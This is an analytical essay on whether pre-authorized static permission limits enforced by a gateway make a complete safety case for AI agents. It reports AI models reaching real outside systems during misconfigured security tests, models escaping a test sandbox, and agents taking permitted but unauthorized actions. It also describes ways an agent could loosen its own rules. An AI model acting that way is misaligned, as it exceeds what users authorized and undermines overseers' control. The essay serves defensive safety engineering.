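# When static permission limits are, and are not, a complete safety case for AI agents

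## The argument from pre-authorization and what a safety case must show

An AI agent is an AI model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. Companies let agents change files, send messages and spend money in order to write software, handle customer requests and operate cloud services. One way to keep an agent safe is to write rules in advance that allow some actions and deny the rest. A component outside the agent then applies those rules to every action the agent attempts. A rule is a static permission limit if it allows or denies an action regardless of what happened earlier in the run. Some engineers conclude that if a person authorized in advance every action an agent is able to take, the agent cannot go rogue.

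Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power defend such conclusions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Writing the argument from pre-authorization as a safety case turns it into a short list of premises that a reviewer can check one at a time.

### Agents, tool calls and the enforcement point

The language model inside an agent produces only text. To act, it writes a request that names a tool and supplies the arguments, for instance a refund tool with an order number and an amount. Ordinary software, called an orchestrator, reads this request (the tool call), runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which then writes its next request. Marc Brooker bases the whole argument of *Agent Safety is a Box* (January 2026) on this division of labor. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web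 Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and works on safety and policy for agents. He points out that running the model changes nothing in the world. Side effects, such as a changed file, a payment, a call to another agent or a 3D print, come from the tools.

If every side effect starts with a tool call, a single checkpoint for tool calls, the enforcement point, can govern all side effects. In Brooker's cloud version, the agent runs in an isolated environment that can send network traffic only to a gateway, which holds the tools and applies the rules. Brooker calls this arrangement a box and the gateway its single hole. The older computer security term for such a checkpoint is "reference monitor", which dates from a 1972 study by James Anderson for the US Air Force.

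### What a safety case contains

The UK Ministry of Defence has long used safety cases. Its guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), takes its definition from a defence standard, under which the argument and evidence must show "that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". A case written for a refund agent in a small shop therefore does not carry over to the same agent at a bank. The guidance also requires evidence that all identified risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, so somebody has to decide how much harm is tolerable before anyone can judge the case.

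Many authors divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result, and the argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. For the claim "this agent cannot issue a refund of $500 or more", the evidence might be the text of the gateway's rules, the network configuration, and a log of tests in which the model tried to issue larger refunds. The argument is that the gateway is the only route to the refund tool and refuses every request of $500 or more.

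A safety case can have good evidence and still fail because its argument is flawed. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues warn in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that logical fallacies can undermine a safety case's claims. A fallacy is easy to miss when each document in the file is sound.

### The argument at its strongest

AI models fit badly into this tradition. Classical safety cases, as Lee and colleagues describe them, depend on predictable components built to a specification, whereas developers discover what a model can do after training it. The company that runs an agent may not even control the model, because an outside supplier can update it without notice. Pre-authorization is appealing because it moves the burden of proof from the model to the gateway, which is ordinary software with a specification. A safety case that rests on the gateway alone still holds if the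 model changes.

The proponents' first reason for putting limits outside the agent is that nothing inside it can guarantee how it will behave. Brooker grants that alignment, careful prompting and steering help an agent succeed more often and at lower cost. But people build agents because they improvise, and that flexibility makes it hard to prove anything about what they will attempt. The other full statement of the position is AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, which Liana Hadarean and Jean-Baptiste Tristan published on the company's security blog in May 2026. They write that a model can hallucinate a harmful action with complete confidence, or fall to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Prompt injection works because models do not reliably distinguish commands from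 data. A rule in the gateway does not take the prompt as input, so wording in the prompt cannot change how the rule is applied.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, give the academic version of this argument in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. In their design, the model proposes an action from a finite list. A function σ then checks the action, its parameters and the context, and returns either "allow" or "deny". Only after an "allow" does a trusted adapter turn the proposal into a real tool call. Their theorem states that if σ is deterministic, contains no language model and sits on every path to the tools, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is off the list or that σ denies. The theorem nearly restates its assumptions, which is acceptable in a safety case because a reviewer can see exactly which facts to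 verify.

Second, people can analyze the rules directly. AWS writes its rules in Cedar, a policy language that leaves out loops and stateful operations so that software can translate a policy into a mathematical formula and reason about it. In an example from Hadarean and Tristan, a discount rule has an exception for limited-edition products, and someone edits the exception to apply only to orders of more than 200 units. The added condition makes the rule look stricter, but it now allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule blocked. The analysis tool reports that the new rule is more permissive. No comparable tool exists for instructions written in a prompt.

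A third reason comes from a theorem that *SoK* (2025), a study of trust and authorization in agents, presents as a failure of static permissions. The paper proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will stay inside a fixed permission set on every input. The proof constructs an agent that simulates another program and performs a forbidden deletion only if that program halts. A perfect checker of agents would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This result counts against predicting whether an agent will obey, but not against enforcing its limits, because a gateway can refuse the deletion without predicting whether the agent will request it.

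The last argument for controlling tool access is that the alternatives have drawbacks. A hard-coded workflow is predictable but loses the adaptability that makes an agent useful. Asking a person to approve each step takes away the agent's autonomy and, as AWS notes, leads to approval fatigue. Controlling tool access avoids these problems, and the post concludes that it can "establish a safety envelope within which the agent can operate freely".

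Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Every action the agent takes passes through the enforcement point.
2. The enforcement point lets through only actions in a set A.
3. A person approved A before the run.
4. Therefore the agent cannot go rogue.

Line 4 is blunter than anything Brooker or AWS writes. Brooker promises a level of safety and control that is impossible without the box, and AWS recommends in its post treating the model as untrusted for defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection. Still, saying that an agent can "operate freely" inside its envelope implies that nobody needs to watch it, and a busy author of a safety case could well stop at line 4.

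### Two meanings of "go rogue"

The argument's conclusion is ambiguous because "go rogue" can mean either to act outside one's permissions or to cause harm that the person who granted them would not accept. Security vendors tend to conflate the two. Snyk's training page *Rogue agents* defines its subject as agents that "deviate from their intended function or authorized scope", which covers both meanings. Palo Alto Networks' *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue* (2025) attributes the problem to excessive access, often granted by administrators who are short of time and approve permissions by default. But an agent that misuses carelessly granted access is still acting within its permissions.

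On the first meaning, the argument is valid. Premises 1 and 2 imply that the agent cannot take an action outside A, and premise 3 is that a person agreed to A.

On the second meaning, the conclusion does not follow, and the more careful proponents agree. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorization security, which means preventing actions that the user or context does not permit, from overall safety, which means preventing all harmful outcomes, including those caused by authorized actions. They call deterministic boundaries necessary for authorization security but insufficient for overall safety. For example, a user with permission to send email can still send harmful messages, and their design does not prevent this. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023), an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a less direct hypothetical, in which an agent that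 is not permitted to take an action emails a person and persuades them to take it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, compares enforcement systems and concludes that blocking unsafe individual actions does not automatically ensure that the agent completes the task safely.

A safety case that moves from "the agent can only do what we approved" to "the agent can only do what we would accept" needs a further premise connecting the two, because they are different claims.

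### The worst permitted trace

The missing premise concerns whole runs. Count each action together with its arguments, so that a $20 refund on one order and a $400 refund on another are different members of A. A trace, t, is the ordered and timed record of the actions in one run. Write H(t) for the harm that a trace does in the setting where the agent works, in whatever unit suits the case: dollars, exposed records, hours of lost service. Write h for the most harm that the people accountable for the system are willing to tolerate. The case from static limits is complete if enforcement holds and

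**max H(t) ≤ h, over all traces t built from A.**

The worst permitted trace is the one that reaches the maximum. The test works because every run of the agent is recorded as one of the traces built from A, so the harm from a run cannot exceed the maximum. This limit doesn't depend on the quality of the model or the skill of any attacker. It is the kind of guarantee the proponents want, but it covers harm instead of permission.

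A static limit checks each action on its own, so it permits allowed actions in any order, at any pace, and repeated for as long as the tools keep running. Someone who approves a list of twelve actions has therefore approved every sequence that anyone could assemble from them, though they may have considered only the list.

A reviewer can't write out all those traces, but needs only an upper bound on the harm any of them could cause. If an agent's only tool adds items to an office shopping list that a person reads before buying anything, the worst trace fills the list with junk and wastes a few minutes, and the reviewer can establish that in one paragraph. In other cases the bound is hard to find or doesn't exist, as when an agent can make payments and no rule limits how many.

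The test deliberately treats the worst trace as if it were going to happen, whereas ordinary risk assessment weighs a hazard's severity against its likelihood. One reason is that an attacker who gains control of an agent through prompt injection will look for the worst trace, so its frequency in normal use is a poor guide to the risk. The other is that a proponent who claims that the model's behavior does not matter cannot then rely on the model's good behavior to exclude a trace.

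An agent that fails the test may still be safe to use. If the maximum harm exceeds h, static limits alone are not a complete safety case, and the author must add evidence either that bad traces are unlikely, from tests of the model or a record of past operation, or that a runtime control will stop a bad trace before the harm passes h. A runtime control is anything that observes the system in operation and can block, slow, stop or undo what it does. With either addition, the case depends on questions that the argument from pre-authorization was meant to avoid, namely how the model tends to behave or how fast and reliably the control reacts.

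### The refund agent

In Brooker's example, a retailer's agent handles refunds and reaches the refund tool through a gateway. The sample policy in *Agent Safety is a Box* permits a call to that tool through one named gateway if the caller's verified identity carries the username "refund-agent" and the amount is below 500 (assumed here to be dollars). The gateway refuses everything else by default. Even if the agent misreads a complaint or follows an attacker's instructions, it cannot issue a refund of $500 or more.

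Earlier in the same post, Brooker describes a different policy in prose, which allows only one refund per order, for no more than the original purchase price. He writes that with this policy we can reason exactly about how large refunds can be without worrying about the latest prompt injection attack. He is right about this policy, because if the agent refunded every order in full, the loss would equal the value of the orders, which the retailer can read from its books. The sample code limits the size of each refund, but not to the purchase price, and it doesn't limit how many refunds the agent issues, even on a single order.

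The two missing conditions have different requirements. To compare a refund with the original price, the gateway must get that price from a source the model cannot alter, because a price supplied by the model could not serve as a check on the model. AWS draws this distinction for a discount rule, where the customer's tier comes from a signed identity token and the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. Given a trustworthy price, the gateway can decide from the current request alone, so the rule is a static limit.

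A limit of one refund per order can be enforced only if some component keeps a record of earlier refunds. Suppose the agent requests an $80 refund on an order, receives approval, and then sends the identical request again. The rule has to allow the first request and refuse the second. But AWS lists as one of Cedar's advantages that a policy always gives the same decision for identical requests, regardless of the state of the system. Such a policy must allow both requests or refuse both, however it is worded. The gateway could keep the record, or the retailer's payment system could keep it and reject the second refund itself. If the payment system enforces the limit, the safety case has to include evidence about that system.

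Such a rule is a history-dependent limit. A person still writes it before the run, and it can be just as deterministic as a static limit, but enforcing it requires a record of what the agent has already done. A static limit depends only on the action a and trusted facts about it, while a history-dependent limit also depends on the trace so far. A rule that refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date is static even though it depends on the time, because it doesn't depend on the agent's earlier actions. AWS's product documentation page *Temporal policies* makes the same distinction, describing standard Cedar policies as stateless and limited to considering the current request.

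People often propose rules that depend on earlier events without remarking on it. Among the sample rules that Bhattarai and Vu offer for a research assistant, one bars confidential content from an email unless an explicit declassification step came first, and another denies access to confidential files if the most recent input was untrusted, unless the user confirms. Brooker (2026), in a March post titled *Music To Build Agents By*, writes that the people he talks to worry about adversarial agents, prompt injection and hallucinations. He thinks the most common problem is more basic, which is that an agent carries on after the job is done, like the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* that keeps fetching water until the house floods. Policy, he writes, should make sure that agents stop when the basin is full. A static limit can cap the size of each action, but to stop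 an agent when the job is done, the gateway has to count its past actions or measure their result.

A history-dependent limit leaves the individual actions in A unchanged but rules out many sequences of them, so the maximum over permitted traces may fall below h. Such a limit is a runtime control, even though its author fixed it in advance, because it works by observing the run. AWS has since added rules of this kind to its gateway, in a language named Dogwood whose release Brooker co-authored (InfoQ, August 2026).

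## Check that the limits are enforced

The argument from pre-authorization holds only if, in the actual installation, every action passes through the enforcement point and the enforcement point allows only actions in the approved set A. A design document cannot establish either condition. The machine that runs the agent may have another route out that is missing from the diagram, or the enforcement point may correctly apply a rule that doesn't match what its author intended.

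### Every effect passes the enforcement point

Computer scientists call this requirement complete mediation, a term from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It requires a system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that it is hard to prove a system prevents all unauthorized use, because this is a negative requirement and the proof must account for every possible threat. They add that designers who focus on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are unbreakable in principle, can come to trust the whole system too much. A safety-case author with a mathematical proof about the gateway's rules can easily make this mistake.

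The refund agent might get around the gateway through a command line on its own machine, a password for the payment system left in a configuration file, or an old copy of the refund tool that still accepts direct calls. AWS states that its enforcement applies to "all tool traffic routed through the Gateway", which sits between the agent and remote tools. That statement doesn't cover commands the agent runs locally or traffic that takes another path. The safety case therefore needs evidence about the network as well as the gateway.

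Such evidence is easier to produce if the network blocks everything except a short list of destinations, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder call fail-safe defaults. If the agent's machine can reach only the gateway and the model, the reviewer has two connections to examine instead of an open-ended list of possible leaks. A mistake in a list of permitted destinations also tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden ones tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

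A gateway can also evaluate its rules without enforcing them. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* reference page describes a LOG_ONLY mode, in which the component that evaluates the rules records whether it would allow or deny each call but does not enforce the decision. An experimental AWS programming interface selects this mode by default. Developers can also set a single rule to log-only, although individual rules are active by default. A gateway left in LOG_ONLY mode lets every call through, but its log of denials can make the rules look enforced.

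### A sealed test environment that was open

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four failures of mediation. In each, one of Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems during a test of its cybersecurity skills. Each test had a fictional scenario in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The prompts said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet.

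Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first report, attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. Neither side knew about it until July, when Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs. A later search found the fourth incident, from January. In the first report, Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating all internet access paths before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

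A safety case for these tests could have used the pre-authorization argument: the model can reach only the machines in the exercise, and the organizers approved attacks on those machines, so the model cannot attack anyone else. This argument is valid, but its first premise was false. The form of the argument could fail only if every action passed an enforcement point that let through only actions in A and an action outside A still took effect, which is a contradiction. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, which fits this reading.

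The incidents are still a reason to test the premise before accepting it. They also give a reviewer little reason to expect the model to respect limits that aren't enforced. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning in the models' behavior, and says that secure infrastructure will always be only one of several necessary layers.

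Inspecting the configuration is not always enough. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A reviewer who had read every setting would have found nothing wrong. To support a claim of isolation, reviewers should therefore try to break it as well as describe how it works.

### The agent cannot change the rules

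Saltzer and Schroeder consider how to establish whether a user named O'Hara could ever access a certain file. This requires checking O'Hara's current permissions, then whether O'Hara can change the permissions on the file, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on.

The same questions apply to an agent. Suppose the gateway loads its rules from a code repository, and the retailer later gives the refund agent a tool for correcting typing errors in that repository. Nobody has touched the refund rule, but the agent can now raise its own limit. An agent can also get around a rule by changing the facts the rule depends on. If a discount rule looks up a customer's tier in a database, an agent that can edit the database can raise the customer's tier and then grant the discount. The reviewer should trace each fact a rule depends on to its source and check that no permitted tool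 can change it there.

The enforcement software also needs protection. In a simple computer that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, a hardware register holds the range of memory a program may use. A program that could load any value into the register could give itself more memory, so the hardware accepts a new value only while a particular bit is on. An ordinary program can turn that bit on only by handing control to the supervisor program at the same moment.

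Some agent software lacks this separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four open-source agent programs: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. In all four, the code that controls access to files runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so an attacker who takes over the input processing may be able to disable the file check too. Programs of this type can also install third-party extensions or modify their own code. The study excludes hosted agents with more tightly controlled boundaries, and its result doesn't apply to a gateway that runs on separate infrastructure.

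### Permitted tools have no wider side effects

Even if every tool call passes through the gateway, the gateway can check only the request. The tool then acts with its own authority, which may be greater than the agent's. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this went wrong at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to any file there. The same directory contained the company's billing records. One user named the billing file to receive the debugging output. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

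The user had no authority over the billing file, and nobody bypassed a check. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. In Hardy's preferred design, the user gives the compiler a capability, a token that identifies a file and authorizes writing to it. The compiler would write debugging output only with the user's token, and the user had none for the billing file.

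An agent's tool can be the same kind of deputy. For example, a reporting tool might save a spreadsheet wherever the agent asks, while running under an account that can also write to the shop's price list. The gateway has approved "save report", but the agent can use it to destroy the price list. The retailer could make the gateway check the destination, or it could run the tool under an account that can write only to a reports folder. The narrower account is safer because it also blocks writes to destinations that the rule's author didn't think of.

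Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when written, but became wrong when someone gave the compiler its extra permission. An inventory of what each tool can do therefore goes out of date whenever somebody changes a tool's account, even if the tool and the gateway's rules stay the same.

### How software checks a stateless rule

If every action goes through the gateway and the tools do only what they are described as doing, what remains is to check which requests the rules allow. If the rules are static, software can check this for all possible requests at once. In Cedar, a request consists of a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context, which includes the tool's arguments. The gateway allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does.

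*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains how to compare two versions of a rule set. A compiler translates each version into a formula and passes both to an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that takes a formula about numbers, text and sets and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The solver looks for a request that one version allows and the other denies. If it proves that no such request exists, the two versions are equivalent.

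AWS's discount rule, in which an edit narrowed the "unless" clause for limited-edition products, is simple enough to work by hand. Both versions require an order of at least 50 units. Let *q* be the number of units, and let *L* mean that the order includes a limited-edition product. The two versions are:

- Old rule: *q* ≥ 50 and not *L*
- New rule: *q* ≥ 50 and not (*L* and *q* > 200)

The solver looks for an order that the new rule allows and the old rule blocks. The order must have at least 50 units to satisfy the new rule, and at most 200, or the new exception would block it. It must also include a limited-edition product, because the old rule would otherwise allow it. Any order that meets these conditions fits, including AWS's order for 73 units.

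The solver also looks for an order that the old rule allows and the new rule blocks. No such order exists, because the old rule allows only orders with no limited-edition product, and the new rule blocks an order of at least 50 units only if it has one. The edit therefore adds permitted orders and removes none, and the tool reports the new rule as "more permissive". AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists the other results as "less permissive", "equivalent" and "incomparable", which means that each version allows something the other blocks.

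The analysis also finds errors within a single rule set. In one of AWS's examples, a rule requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, so it can never allow anything. In another, a rule accepts orders of 100 units or more or fewer than 100, so its condition is always true. In a third, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and another forbids them any refund below $500. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but together they block every refund to a gold customer.

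*Cedar* (2024), a paper on the language's design, reports that the translation is sound and complete: if the analysis finds no counterexample, none exists, and any counterexample it reports is real. Cedar lets groups contain other groups, so a solver could propose a false counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Ruling out such loops for all possible teams would make the problem undecidable, so the compiler rules them out only for the finite set of entities that the rules can access, which is sufficient.

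*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs that five such analyses are correct, assuming that the solver is. A demonstration tool built on these analyses found potential authoring mistakes in three of eight example applications from Cedar's developers. The median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. AWS's production service uses a separate version of the code, which developers test every day against the proved version. This is unusually strong evidence about what a set of static rules permits, but the guarantee does not cover rules with memory.

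### A well-formed rule can be the wrong rule

The formulas contain the rules but not the author's intention. The software can show that the discount rule is now more permissive, but it can't determine whether the retailer wanted that. Brooker's sample refund rule leaves out the limit of one refund per order, but this omission creates no contradiction for the software to find.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that is harder to spot. A musician shares an album through an app and writes that band members may download any track. One encoding gives each user a role and permits downloads for anyone whose role is "band member". The rule is valid and reads like the original sentence, but it lets a member of any band download the album. The correct version links the album to its band and the band to its members. According to the paper, no later check can detect this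 error, so a reviewer has to catch it when deciding what data the rules will use.

Saltzer and Schroeder predicted that people would make errors of this kind when they had to translate their protection needs into a radically different specification language. Many policy authors now leave the translation to a language model. AWS's product offers this and checks the output with Cedar's analysis. Vatsa and colleagues tested such translations on 200 cases, each with an independently prepared reference policy. A model writing Cedar directly produced a policy equivalent to the reference 66% of the time. Their own system, AutoCedar, reached 89% with the same model.

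AutoCedar does better because it separates the statement of intent from the policy. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves small statements one at a time, each traceable to a sentence in the requirements. The software combines them into "floors", which are requests that the policy must allow, and "ceilings", which it must not exceed. The solver checks the finished policy against both. A safety case can use this method without the rest of AutoCedar. For the refund agent, someone other than the rule's author could write a ceiling that excludes refunds of $500 or more, and the solver could prove that every later version of the policy stays within it. The ceiling may be wrong, but it is shorter than the policy and changes less often, so people can review it more carefully.

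### The undecidability objection

The December 2025 survey *SoK* raises a more basic objection, concluding that static permissions are structurally incapable of governing agents. It supports this with its theorem that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will stay inside a fixed permission set.

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure answers it for every program and input. The survey's proof takes four steps:

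1. Suppose a checker V correctly labels every agent "safe" or "unsafe".
2. Take any program M and any input w. Build an agent whose instructions are to ignore everything from outside, simulate M running on w, and perform a forbidden deletion if and only if M halts.
3. Give this agent to V. If V answers "unsafe", the agent will at some point attempt the deletion, so M halts on w. If V answers "safe", the agent never attempts it, so M runs forever.
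4. V has therefore solved the halting problem for M and w. Since M and w were arbitrary, V cannot exist.

The proof is correct, but it is about what an agent will attempt, and a gateway only has to block forbidden requests. If M halts, the agent requests the deletion and the gateway blocks it. If M runs forever, the agent never sends the request. The forbidden deletion doesn't take effect in either case.

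The survey extends its argument to checks that consider the current context. A harmless command to list files may precede a command to delete them all, and a checker that looks only at the present step cannot foresee the deletion. The same reply works if deletion is outside A, because the gateway can refuse the delete command when it arrives. The reply fails if every step is inside A, because the gateway never refuses anything. This happens in the survey's example of an agent that uses its permission to read email to extract password reset links. The problem is serious, but it results from what A contains, not from undecidability.

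Undecidability becomes an obstacle if a rule requires the gateway to predict what a program will do. Suppose a permitted tool runs any script the agent writes, and the rule allows only scripts that never delete a customer record. To apply this rule exactly, the gateway would have to determine whether an arbitrary script will ever delete one, which is undecidable in general, like the halting problem. The solution is to enforce the limit closer to the effect, for instance by running scripts under a database account that cannot delete records, so that the database refuses each attempted deletion. A reviewer should therefore check that the gateway can decide every rule from the request and trusted facts alone, without predicting what a program will do.

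### Evidence to ask for

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) sets out a rule for test environments: a claim can be no stronger than the weakest dimension of evidence it needs. The same standard applies to evidence about enforcement, so a complete proof about the Cedar rules adds little to a safety case that contains no test of the network.

For the network, the reviewer should ask for results from tests run inside the agent's environment, showing that the agent can reach only the gateway and the model. A supplier's statement is not enough, because Anthropic and its partner both wrongly believed the connection was closed. A test from last quarter is also weak evidence if someone has since changed the network. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify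 the configuration before every cybersecurity evaluation and to keep access keys outside the environment. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision.

For each permitted tool, the inventory of side effects should list the account the tool runs under, everything that account can change, spend or send, and which arguments the agent chooses. If a tool runs code, the inventory should also cover whatever that code could do. If an entry describes only the tool's purpose, whoever wrote it probably didn't check the account.

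Records of rule changes should show who made each change, who approved it and whether the analysis found the new version more permissive. The reviewer also needs a list of the accounts that can edit the rules, switch the gateway to log-only mode or alter the facts the rules depend on. The reviewer should compare this list with the accounts in the tool inventory, because if an account appears in both, the agent may be able to loosen its own limits.

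Finally, someone should attempt actions that the rules deny and confirm that they fail. Normal use rarely includes attempts at improper access, as Saltzer and Schroeder note, so it reveals little about whether the limits are enforced. The tester should send the forbidden calls straight to the gateway instead of asking the agent to make them, since AWS's gateway hides tools that the rules would always deny and the model may never try them. For the refund agent, the tester would try a refund of exactly $500 and a call without a verified identity, then repeat both while the gateway restarts. The tester should check the balance in the payment system rather than the gateway's log, because a gateway in log-only mode would record a denial and still let the money go out.

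## Check that a person approved each action

The third premise is that a person approved the set A before the run. A reviewer can usually confirm that somebody approved the rules, because a policy file has an author and a change record lists an approver. It is harder to tell whether that approval covers what the agent later does with the permissions.

### Approving a class and approving an instance

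A manager who tells an agent "delete this file now" approves an instance, one action on one object at one moment. If the manager instead grants a permission such as "may delete files", they approve a class, which covers every deletion the agent could ever make, including deletions of files that don't exist yet. Pre-authorization applies to classes because nobody can list next month's actions one by one.

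Two actions in a class can differ in ways that matter a great deal to the person who approved the class. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. The agent can move a generated thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Moving it to the Trash is a reasonable way to follow the instruction, but deleting it permanently may not be. A static limit can distinguish the two actions if its author thought of the difference, because the deletion mode is an argument in the tool call. But it can't distinguish a thumbnail nobody wants from one the user meant to keep unless a trusted record marks which is which.

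People also disagree about what an approval covers. Pochampally had three computer science students label 156 such scenarios, choosing whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79. For the other 77, no rule could have matched every student's reading of the instruction.

A reviewer can avoid these disputes by asking whether the approver would accept the worst action in the class. If so, the approval covers each individual action in the class, whatever the agent's reason for it. Under Brooker's sample policy, the worst single refund is just under $500 to a customer who is owed nothing, and a large retailer might well accept that. On a company's shared drive, the worst action allowed by "may delete files" is deleting the only copy of the accounts. Few people who grant that permission would accept that deletion if someone described it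 to them.

### What the system permits and what the person authorized

Often, one person sets an agent's permissions and another gives it work. For example, an administrator might let the agent cancel any job in a project, because some task will eventually need that. An employee then asks it to cancel one job. If the agent also cancels a second job, the administrator's permissions allow it, but the employee didn't approve it.

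*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes technical permission, which means that the platform will not stop an action, from organizational delegation, which means that somebody assigned the work. Access control enforces permission, whereas delegation depends on process, review and convention. In Kanchi's example, an engineer with access to a live system decides on their own to restart a service that belongs to another team. The system allows the restart, but the company would still treat it as an incident. Kanchi writes P for the actions the system permits and D for the smaller set that the instructions assign. An action is out of authorization, and counts as a violation, when an agent uses it to change something and it is in P but not in D.

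In the argument from pre-authorization, A is P. The administrator did approve A, but a reader can easily take the premise that a person approved A to mean that the person who delegated the task approved everything the agent did.

### How often agents overstep

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents take actions that their permissions allow but the user did not authorize. Its test suite, AuthorizationBench (October 2026), starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. The researchers turned each case into a task for an agent in a simulated workplace, then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to reach 286 tasks.

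Each task has an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions outside the assignment. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix, but it also posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. This is a violation because the user never authorized a post. A run counts as out of authorization if the agent takes any listed action, even if it finishes the task and causes no harm.

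The simulated workplace doesn't block the listed actions, because the researchers wanted to see what agents do when they can overstep. Every task can be completed without overstepping. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any listed action the agent proposes, but otherwise stays silent.

Zhang and colleagues ran the tasks with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), each at low and high reasoning effort. They used three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its loop. Agents took unauthorized actions in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). The rate was also 19.1% among runs that completed the task.

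To compare causes, the researchers built 87 pairs of tasks that differ in whether the pressure on the agent is malicious. In the malicious version, somebody has planted an instruction or a forged approval for the agent to find. In the other, the pressure is ordinary, such as a vague instruction or an approved procedure that takes more steps than a shortcut. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection. A safety case that treats prompt injection as the only reason agents misuse their permissions therefore omits ordinary pressure, which is also a common cause.

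Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task. Asking may well help, since the simulated user refused every listed action it was asked about. But the study didn't assign which agents would ask, so those that did may be more careful in other ways. Real users are also less consistent than the simulated one.

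The paper concludes that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond what they authorized in one of them. That is too strong, because every task is based on a known failure and puts the agent under pressure. The rate in ordinary work could be much lower, but the count also leaves out any overstep that isn't on the task's list. The results do show that current agents, with no attacker present, will use permissions in ways the user didn't authorize.

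### Scope that nobody wrote down

Some coding agents come with a permission checker, usually a second language model that reads each proposed action and decides whether the user's request covers it. The checker is meant to approve individual actions, which a list of permissions doesn't do. In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Each task has a reference answer that defines what the agent may change.

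Under the original requests, Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%), and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of authorized actions. Each checker judged only the actions of its own product's agent, so these figures can't be used to rank the checkers.

The cause was mostly missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The reference answer allows deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting somebody else's files, and the checker approved. A more capable checker can't infer a restriction that nobody stated, and replacing the checker with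 a stronger model from the same company didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 on a repeat test, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict and the product treats a refusal as a block.

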